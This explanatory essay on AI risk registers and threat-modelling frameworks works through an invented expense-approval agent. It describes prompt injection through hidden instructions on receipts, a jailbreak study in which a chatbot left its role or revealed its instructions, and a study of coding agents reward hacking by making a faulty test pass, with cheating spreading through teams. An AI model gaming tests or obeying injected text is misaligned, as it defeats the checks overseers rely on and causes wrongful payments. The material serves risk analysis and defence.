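After 3,000 clean tests, the system could still make about 1,000 errors in a million tasks. The true rate might be much lower. At 1 in 100,000, the company should expect about 10 errors in a million tasks, and 3,000 tests would come out clean 97% of the time. A clean result can't show which of these two rates is correct, although one means a hundred times as many errors as the other.

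Even this bound holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real claims. If the company tests 100 receipts 30 times each, and the agent always treats the same receipt the same way, the 3,000 runs count as only 100 tests and the upper bound rises to about 3%. The bound is also no use for injected receipts if the tests use a fixed list of attacks, because an employee can keep rewording an injection until it works.

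Tests can help fill in the response column even when they are of little use for estimating likelihood. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) suggest looking at a model's wrong answers and removing the permissions it would need to act on them. Their invented example is an assistant that summarises classified notes, some of which have no classification marking. Three wrong answers would mislabel the unmarked lines or disclose them without review. Removing two of the assistant's ten permissions, to edit the notes and to summarise unmarked lines, blocks all three but not the correct answer.

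The equivalent in the expense system is to stop the model from setting payment amounts. This is a sensible use of test results, though the paper illustrates the method with a single question and doesn't test it on a model. A test also can't reveal an error that none of its questions would trigger.

### When every copy shares one model

Suppose a vendor sells the expense agent to many companies, whose copies together handle a million claims a month. If each claim independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of being wrongly approved, there would be 10 wrong approvals a month on average, and more than 20 in only about one month in 600.

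Now suppose the model almost never makes scattered errors, but a hotel chain might change its invoices and cause the model to read the booking number as the total. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000 in any month, and it would affect 10,000 claims. The expected number of errors is again 10 a month (0.001 × 10,000), but nearly every month would have none, and about one month in 1,000 would have 10,000.

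At $250 an error, the expected loss is $2,500 a month in both cases, so a register that multiplies likelihood by severity gives them the same score. But a vendor that could easily pay $2,500 every month might not survive a bill for $2.5 million. The 3,000 tests would not show the difference either, because they used old receipts, which don't include the new invoice.

Different rows can also share a cause. A new version of the model might both misread more receipts and follow more injected instructions. All three responses rely on checks by the payment service, so one bug there could disable them all.

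The company can still add up the expected losses, which come to $28,000 a year whether or not the rows are connected. But it can multiply the rows' probabilities only if the rows are independent. If two rows each have a 10% chance of a very bad year, the chance that both go badly is 1% if they are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they share a cause. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Dropping the assumption takes a lot of work, though, because a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs whose connections someone would have to estimate.

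A second reviewer also helps less when it runs on the same model as the agent. If the agent and reviewer each miss 1 bad claim in 100 independently, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But a reviewer that is a copy of the agent's model may miss nearly all the bad claims that the agent missed. Using a different vendor's model should help, but Churilov found 104 package names that five models had all invented.

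### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

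Some agents worked alone, and others could read a record of their teammates' code. In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and in each network Vaid planted one agent that always cheated.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
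| Record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| Network, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| Network, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. On the networks' first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

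Cheating could also carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem.

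Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in an expense system. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

For a risk register, the gap between 7% and 94% matters more than either number. A company that tested the agent alone and entered 7% as the likelihood would badly underestimate it for the same agent in a team. If the expense agents could read one another's past decisions, they might treat one wrong approval as a precedent. The company should therefore test them together, with some bad approvals already in the record.

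### When an update voids a row

A likelihood estimated from testing applies only to the system tested. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 did. The second group, unlike the first, worked in teams, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that one added sentence can make an old likelihood useless.

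A new tool can change the risk even if the model and its instructions stay the same. Suppose the company installs a receipt scanner that sometimes drops decimal points. The model now receives "$4800" for a $48.00 meal and reads it correctly. The row in the risk register is now wrong, even though the model's old error rate may still be right.

Many companies review their risk registers on a fixed schedule. California's SB 53, as Delaney and colleagues describe it, similarly requires large AI developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that events such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption should also trigger an update.

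The expense company could record the model version, instructions and tools next to each likelihood, and treat the number as out of date when any of them changes. Repeating 3,000 tests after every small edit may cost too much, so the company could run a smaller set first and keep the payment limits strict until it has run all 3,000.

### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the score in *CORTEX*. They sort more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. They start with likelihood times impact, transformed so that severe risks count for more, then adjust for the setting, applicable regulations, technical exposure (including drift), deployment conditions and the risk that remains after mitigation. Finally, they use a simulation to show how much the score could vary.

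CORTEX addresses a real weakness of ordinary risk scores, which don't change when the system does. But Muhammad and colleagues list their contributions as a classification, a scoring method and links to existing regulations, not evidence that systems with higher scores go on to have more or worse incidents. The incident reports can't supply a likelihood by themselves either, because they don't record how many tasks went well, and fifty reported failures could come from a thousand tasks or a billion.

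Combining so many factors can also make a score harder to use. If the expense agent's score rises from 60 to 70, the head of finance needs to know whether the agent is making more mistakes or a new regulation applies to it.

### Linking scenarios to capability tests

SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, keeps the factors separate and estimates each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

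1. Choose scenarios that represent the main risks.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk if attackers don't use AI.
4. Choose capability tests that are relevant to the factors.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given test score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that produces a range of possible losses.

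The expected yearly damage from a cyberattack is *A* × *F* × *P* × *D*, where *A* is the number of attackers, *F* is how many attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. *P* is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps worked. In the injected receipt example, ten dishonest employees who each make four attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and a $3,000 loss per success, would cost the company an expected $6,000 a year.

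*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion between them. That took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, so the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other scenarios. The results suggested that the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

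The simulated experts estimated probabilities close to those of the human experts, but they predicted less total risk and were more certain. In another check, the simulated experts gave similar answers whichever of two related capability tests they used. These checks show some consistency, but they don't show that the estimates are right. SaferAI says it has not yet validated its models against real incidents.

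The method can represent some shared causes. For instance, an attacker's skill can affect several steps of an attack at once. But SaferAI treats most factors as independent and assumes that defences stay the same. A commenter on its post objected that the number of attacks would rise sharply if they became very profitable, and that victims would then spend more on defence. The same could happen with injected receipts if one employee used one to get a holiday paid for and told colleagues. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total risk. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that estimating factors separately shows where the risk comes from, but admitted that it hadn't compared the two approaches.

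SaferAI defends using imperfect numbers by pointing to nuclear power. A 1975 study of reactor accidents was heavily criticised, and the US regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had found that much of the risk came from seemingly minor faults, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults that same year. This example is a better argument for writing down assumptions where others can criticise them, which it supports well, than for trusting the first set of numbers.

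SaferAI is now applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where validation will be harder. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out, experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological attacks mostly have to reason about events that have never happened. The cyber risk models also describe people who use AI to attack, and have no term for harm that an AI system does without an attacker. SaferAI says it is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control over AI.

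The expense company can check its register more easily, because its failures are small and frequent enough to count. If the register predicts 48 wrong approvals in 24,000 claims, a careful audit of 5,000 randomly chosen claims should find about ten. If the audit finds 40, the company knows the row is wrong and can correct it.

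## Frameworks written for AI systems, and how much they cover

Researchers, consultancies and government bodies have written many frameworks to help teams foresee what could go wrong with an AI system, and several start from STRIDE. Some redefine its six categories or add a seventh. Others pair it with a second checklist, divide the system into layers, or list known attacks and risks.

### Redefining the six letters

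*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps STRIDE's six categories but redefines each one for machine learning. Mauri and Damiani published a different framework with the same name in 2021. The examples below apply the 2026 definitions to the expense agent.

| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Example in the expense system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A firm offers cheap access to a well-known model and keeps a copy of every receipt |
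| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An employee plants false examples among the old claims that the company uses for fine-tuning |
| Repudiation | Provenance loss | The company keeps no logs, so nobody can trace a wrong payment to the text that caused it |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | An employee questions the fine-tuned model until it reveals a colleague's medical receipt |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | A receipt contains text designed to use as much computing as possible |
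| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A line on a receipt gets the agent to ignore its rules |

The fake model provider is the most useful addition, because the expense diagram doesn't show a model provider. Most of the other examples are specific versions of threats that were already headings in the list of 46.

A team that used only the new meanings would also lose some coverage. Forging an employee's email address would no longer count as spoofing, because this ordinary fraud doesn't impersonate a model. The misread $48.00 receipt, which fit poorly under tampering before, would no longer fit there at all. Treating a jailbreak as elevation of privilege makes sense for the expense agent, where a successful one can order a payment, but less sense for a chatbot that writes an offensive joke, because the user gains no new rights.

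Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the framework on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It ran on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and counted an attack as successful if the chatbot left its assigned role, revealed its instructions or produced prohibited content. The success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped formatting from retrieved documents, put markers around customers' emails and told the model how to treat them.

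This drop shows how well the defences worked against those prompts. It does not show whether STRIDE-AI finds more threats than STRIDE, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE. The framework identified prompt injection through emails as a serious risk, but researchers had known about it for years. The defences might also do much worse elsewhere. In the AgentDojo results that Hempel and colleagues compared, marking outside text as data did not reduce successful attacks.

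### Adding a letter

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's original categories and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting hostile text in what an agent remembers or reads), unsafe tool invocation, and reasoning subversion (corrupting the steps that lead to a decision).

If the expense company applies the new letter only to the agent's circle, the list grows from 46 threats to 47. The extra entry adds little, because prompt injection already fits elevation of privilege and a false rule in the policy store is tampering. The letter may still help, because a team new to language models might not think of prompt injection when it reads "elevation of privilege". But the letter covers at least four problems with different defences, so it doesn't help the team choose a defence.

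ASTRIDE is also an automated tool. Three image-reading models each list the threats they find in a system diagram, and a fourth model merges the lists. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples and set aside a sixth of the data for testing. They conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but report no precision or recall. Their evidence consists of training curves, which they say suggest overfitting, and sample outputs. In one sample, a model listed one threat before training and three afterwards. This shows that the model learned to use the new labels, but not that it would find the threats that matter in a real system.

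### A second checklist for the model

Shostack leaves STRIDE unchanged for the whole system and adds PHANTOM-B for the parts that contain a language model. Its eight threats would apply to the expense agent roughly like this:

- **Prompt injection:** an employee's note persuades the agent to approve a claim.
- **Hallucination:** the agent reads $48.00 as $4,800, or its summary mentions a conference that never took place.
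- **Anthropomorphization:** the company expects the agent to feel bad about approving false claims.
- **Non-explainability:** an employee asks why the agent sends all her claims to the manager, and nobody can tell her.
- **Training issues:** the model learned from bad data, which someone may or may not have planted.
- **Over-reliance:** the manager approves every summary because reading the receipts takes too long.
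- **Missing security engineering:** the company built the agent in a hurry and forgot to make employees log in.
- **Biases:** the agent questions receipts in foreign languages more often than receipts in English.

Only prompt injection requires an attacker, which is the biggest difference from STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE. Non-explainability and bias are also missing from the list of 46. Shostack adds that asking the model to explain its decision doesn't solve non-explainability, since it will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

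His example of over-reliance comes from a threat-modelling class, where a student called a diagram drawn by a language model "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries, which the class had just discussed.

Shostack intends the eight threats as prompts for discussion, so a problem can fit two of them or none exactly. This makes the overlap less of a weakness than it would be in a classification. But PHANTOM-B includes no defences, on the grounds that other sources cover them and that they change faster than the threats. A team that lists "hallucination" as a threat still has to work out for itself that the payment service should compare each order with the claim form.

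Shostack rates PHANTOM-B as low-effort to learn and use, and MITRE ATLAS as high-effort for both. He rates the effort of learning MAESTRO as "very high", partly because it doesn't follow the four questions he helped develop, and marks three of its other columns "not evaluated". These ratings are his opinions, and he doesn't report testing any of the frameworks with users.

### Going layer by layer

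MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), by the AI researcher Ken Huang, divides a system into seven layers. The team using it looks for threats in each layer.

| Layer | What it contains in the expense system |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The rented language model |
| 2. Data operations | The receipt inbox and policy store |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the loop, including any open-source libraries |
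| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server and the agent's credential for the payment service |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The tests on old receipts and the monthly count of approvals |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and audits, which apply to all the other layers |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The manager, the payment service and any other agents |

Several of these things are missing from the expense diagram. For example, the diagram doesn't show the company's tests, so the list of 46 omits the threat of an employee editing the test receipts to hide a rise in errors. A modeller who added the tests as a data store would find that threat with STRIDE. Much of MAESTRO's benefit therefore comes from helping the team draw a more complete diagram of the system.

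*Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies STRIDE and MAESTRO to an agent that books flights. It recommends STRIDE alone when the agent only passes data between an employee and an internal database, because replacing the agent with ordinary software would not materially change the threats. This seems to overestimate STRIDE, since a language model could still misreport what it found in the database. The guide recommends MAESTRO when the agent can also use outside booking services and company approvals. It argues that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once, which violates STRIDE's assumption that each element has one role.

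Bishop Fox includes errors that involve no attacker. A flight-booking agent might book for the wrong employee, choose the wrong San Jose, or pick the right date in the wrong year because later flights are cheaper. Sensible defences include a price limit and asking for an employee number when a name is ambiguous.

The layers help less in locating these errors. Bishop Fox puts them in layer 7, the agent ecosystem, although the fault may well be in the model. It also treats an agent with too many permissions as a layer 6 problem in one example and a layer 4 problem in another. MAESTRO's layers overlap in practice, as STRIDE's categories do.

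Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. They argue that STRIDE is inadequate for such agents because it treats the system as static and cannot represent an agent's reasoning. They attacked a prototype by replaying network traffic to overload it and by altering the log file it used as memory. Both attacks slowed the agent or made it adapt badly. But the first is denial of service and the second is tampering, which are both STRIDE categories, so neither is evidence that a team needs MAESTRO.

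### Lists of attacks and risks

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue for attacks on ordinary computer networks, and according to Shostack most of the tactics overlap. ATLAS is most useful once a team has identified a threat and wants to know how someone would carry it out. For the expense agent, a hidden instruction appears in the list of 46 as a single event. A team thinking about an attacker's techniques might realise that the employee would first submit several small claims to see how the agent responds, and the company could look for that pattern. Because ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, an honest receipt that the model misreads doesn't fit naturally into it.

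OWASP lists ten risks for language-model applications and, in the 2026 edition of a newer list, ten for agents. Shostack finds little in the first list that is unique. He points out that "sensitive information disclosure" and "system prompt leak" are both cases of STRIDE's information disclosure. One entry, "excessive agency", fits the expense agent well. It means giving a system more authority than its oversight justifies.

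Nguyen and colleagues describe the ten risks for agents as goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain flaws, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. For the expense system, the risk about trust adds decision fatigue, which the STRIDE chart doesn't prompt a modeller to consider. Cascading failures would cover a wrong approval that spreads to the model that reviews payments at the end of the month.

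The "Rogue Agents" entry could describe either an agent that an attacker has taken over or a model that misbehaves without an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues summarise it as "rogue agent misalignment", which suggests that it doesn't require a compromise. An agent that had learned in training to close claims too readily would therefore fit. A single misread receipt fits poorly, because an occasional mistake doesn't really make an agent rogue.

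Chu objects that a designer can't tell from labels like OWASP's where to put a defence. In one of Chu's examples, a malicious email tool secretly copied messages to an outsider. In another, a project file could make GitHub Copilot run code. Chu classifies both under OWASP's "insecure plugin design", but defending against the email tool means checking what a company installs, while defending against the Copilot flaw means isolating what tools return. The objection is fair, though the label comes from an older edition of OWASP's list, and the number Chu gives it, LLM07, now refers to system prompt leaks.

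The table compares how the frameworks would classify three failures of the expense agent. Some of the placements are debatable.

| Framework | Hidden instruction on a receipt | $48.00 read as $4,800 | Misleading summary that the manager believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege | Tampering, a poor fit | Tampering, a poor fit |
| STRIDE-AI | Alignment bypass | No category | No category |
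| ASTRIDE | Agent-specific attack | Unsafe tool invocation, a partial fit | Tampering, a poor fit |
| PHANTOM-B | Prompt injection | Hallucination | Hallucination and over-reliance |
| MAESTRO | Layer 2 or 7 | Layer 7 | No clear layer |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection | No category | No category |
| OWASP list for agents | Goal hijacking | No clear category | Exploitation of trust, a partial fit |

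Every framework has a category for the hidden instruction, including STRIDE, which dates from 1999. They differ much more on failures without an attacker, which PHANTOM-B covers best.

### Scores for sixteen frameworks

The best-known attempt to measure coverage is Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of 16 frameworks. For each threat, they gave a framework 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence, so the lowest possible average is 1. They count a threat as covered if it scored at least 2.

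| Framework | Threats covered | Threats with a direct defence |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Department of Defense's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by Amazon Web Services researchers | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |

OWASP's 65.3% overstates its coverage, because most of the threats it counts are addressed only indirectly. Of the 193 threats on the list, OWASP's guidance addressed 28 directly, 98 indirectly and 67 barely. The score also combines five OWASP documents, including one on MAESTRO, so a team that read only the list of ten risks would probably get less coverage.

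"Indirect" coverage can be very slight. An accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office covers 40.9% of the threats on this measure, although Nguyen and colleagues note that it contains no specific technical controls. Its score comes from general practices such as keeping records and monitoring performance.

The way they built the list probably lowered the scores. They told the language model that drafted the threats to explain how each differed from risks already documented for single models, including those in NIST's publications, and then scored NIST's frameworks against that list. This is a reasonable way to find new threats, but it leaves out many that older frameworks were written to cover. A company with one expense agent would probably find those frameworks more useful than the scores suggest.

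On average, frameworks covered at most 23% of the threats from non-determinism, since the mean score was 1.231 and any covered threat scores at least one point above the minimum of 1. The Defense Department's toolkit scored highest, averaging 1.68 because it requires continuous monitoring. But two of the category's 34 threats concern specialised planning algorithms that many agents don't use, and no framework covered either. They also all missed "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all that would be hard to address directly.

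The paper's abstract also contradicts its scores. It states that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category, but OWASP averaged 2.16 on the 19 threats about identity. If OWASP had covered only nine of them, its average could have been at most (9 × 3 + 10 × 1) / 19, or 1.95, so it must have covered more than half. The broad finding that frameworks give little help with non-determinism is plausible, but small differences between the scores mean little.

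### Which threats researchers study

Chu measured research effort rather than the frameworks' content, placing the survey's 116 papers on a grid with seven layers, similar to MAESTRO's, and four time spans. The time spans cover attacks that take effect at once, later in the same session, in a later session, or after a delay unrelated to sessions, as with a trigger planted in training. Some papers went in more than one cell, so there were 144 placements.

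Only nine placements (6.3%) fell in the six cells that combine the top three layers with the two longest time spans. An even spread over the 28 cells would have put about 31 there. Chu argues that these cells contain the most severe threats and that researchers are neglecting them.

The gap in research is probably real, but its exact size depends on one person's judgement. Chu coded all the papers alone and assigned ambiguous ones to the lower layer and shorter time span, which moves papers out of the neglected region. Chu also included 26 recent papers specifically because they addressed thinly studied areas, which has the opposite effect. The share stayed below 9% when Chu tested different assumptions.

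The evidence on severity is weaker. A count of papers doesn't measure how severe a threat is. Chu supports the claim about severity with three examples: secret collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misalignment. But Chu's own scheme puts memory in the third layer, outside the neglected region.

Chu also offers a flawed proof that a defence at one layer gives no protection against an attack at another. Chu argues that because each layer has its own kind of data, an attack hidden in one layer changes nothing that a defence at another can see, but an attack at one layer can change the data at another. For example, a poisoned model in the first layer can change the tool calls in the fourth, and the payment service can reject them.

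Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, separate threats that people have described from those they have tested. They reviewed 66 studies and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and published code, prompts or data. Most tested attacks on an agent's reasoning, memory or tools, usually with a single agent. Few examined long-lasting attacks or attacks that exploit the relationship between an agent and a person. Baek and colleagues caution that this pattern describes the studies they selected, not the whole field. Still, the pattern suggests that the company can find much better evidence about hidden instructions on receipts than about managers who trust bad summaries.

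### The missing trial

None of this shows that teams find more real problems with a newer framework than with STRIDE, and there appears to be no published trial that compares them. Researchers have run controlled experiments on versions of STRIDE. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) is a published plan for another experiment, which tests how well participants who are given a finished diagram can tell real threats from false ones. It also uses STRIDE and doesn't compare it with a framework for AI systems.

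A fair trial would need a list of problems that favours neither side. The student experiments used lists based on STRIDE, and Aviv and colleagues used one based on a framework for AI agents.

One solution would be to build the list from failures that actually occur. Researchers could give the expense system's design to 40 teams, half using STRIDE alone and half using STRIDE with PHANTOM-B. They would then run the agent for six months, record every failure, and count how many each team had predicted. They should also count false alarms and hours spent, since a longer checklist will almost certainly produce a longer list of threats. Without such a trial, the case for the newer frameworks rests on the kinds of failure they mention.

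### Starting from losses

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from safety engineering, where teams use it for aircraft and other systems in which accidents can be fatal. Nancy Leveson developed it, and she and John Thomas published a fuller guide in 2018. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system properly, which can happen even if every part works as designed. *RL-STPA* (2026) gives its five steps:

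1. Decide which losses to prevent, which states of the system could lead to them, and where the system ends.
2. Draw who or what controls each part, and what information comes back.
3. Work out how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.
5. Write requirements that would prevent it.

An attacker can appear in the fourth step, but doesn't have to.

#### One unsafe action in the expense system

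Suppose the company wants to avoid both losing money and leaving employees out of pocket. One dangerous state is paying a sum it doesn't owe, and the control action to examine is the agent's payment order. STPA has four standard categories of unsafe action.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't order a payment when it should | An honest employee waits two months for $900 and pays interest on a credit card |
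| The agent orders a payment when it shouldn't | It orders $4,800 for a $48.00 meal |
| The agent orders a payment too early, too late or out of sequence | It pays a $3,000 claim before the manager has answered |
| The agent stops an action too soon or continues it too long | It keeps paying a monthly phone allowance after the employee has left |

Next, the team considers why the agent might order $4,800. The model could misread the total, a scanner could drop the decimal point, or an employee could hide an instruction on the receipt. STPA treats all three as causes of the same unsafe action, so the team doesn't need to decide first whether the problem is an attack or a mistake.

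The resulting requirement might be that the company never pays more than the employee spent. Comparing each order with the claim form only partly enforces this, because a dishonest employee can enter a false amount on the form. If the employee used a company card, the card record would be a better check.

Drawing the returning information also shows that the original diagram is missing two arrows. None of its seven arrows goes from the ledger to the agent, so the agent can't check whether it has already paid a claim. No arrow goes back to the employee either. A message saying "We have paid you $4,800 for lunch" would give an honest employee a chance to report the error. The STRIDE chart applies only to elements already on the diagram, so it doesn't prompt a modeller to notice a missing arrow.

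STPA also handles the misleading summary better than the STRIDE chart does. In STPA, the manager is a controller who approves claims, and a controller can do the wrong thing because of a false belief about the system. For the two-week hotel stay, the team can require the software to show the conference dates next to the dates of the stay.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes safety analyses like STPA as rigorous but labour-intensive. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so the company can't use it to estimate whether to expect two overpayments a year or two hundred. It also has no catalogue of attacks, so a team that has never heard of prompt injection might not think of it as a cause. The restaurant that the agent falsely accuses of issuing fake receipts will appear in the analysis only if someone includes outsiders' losses in the first step.

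#### Applications to AI

Researchers have only recently begun to use STPA on advanced AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. It identifies eight dangerous states and, for each one, sets a rule that the system must not enter that state. *RL-STPA* adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules an engineer wrote.

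*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies the method to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The analysis treats the model, the checks on its output and the engineer on duty as controllers. It finds that the tool might fail to log a call to the model, or email a report that still contains errors. Someone might also tamper with the system description to influence the results. STRIDE would cover the missing log and the tampering, but probably not the faulty report. The same risks apply to automated STRIDE tools such as ASTRIDE.

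*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example for agents. Its hypothetical agent resolves calendar conflicts with three tools that list events, change events and send emails. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the colleague, even though no attacker is involved and each tool works correctly.

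Doshi and colleagues simplify the STPA steps. They list the people affected, including those who only receive the emails, then what each person values and how the agent could harm what they value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value prompt notice, so the agent must leave private details out of emails unless the user agrees, and must tell every attendee when it changes an event.

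They then turn the requirements into rules that software outside the model can enforce. The software blocks private data from entering an email, requires an email to each attendee after a change, lets routine emails through, and asks the user about unclear cases. To do this, it needs labels showing which data is private and what each tool can do.

Doshi and colleagues checked a mathematical model of this design with Alloy, a program that searches through possible sequences of steps for one that breaks a rule. Alloy quickly found a leak when the model left out the rules, but found none when they were included, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. Alloy searches only sequences up to a set length, and the researchers had not yet built the software for a real agent. The result also depends on correct labels, since a medical appointment labelled "public" would still end up in the email.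 The rules also don't check whether the agent has chosen the right meeting to move. An agent could meet both requirements while cancelling a job interview to make room for a team lunch, as long as it promptly told everyone involved.
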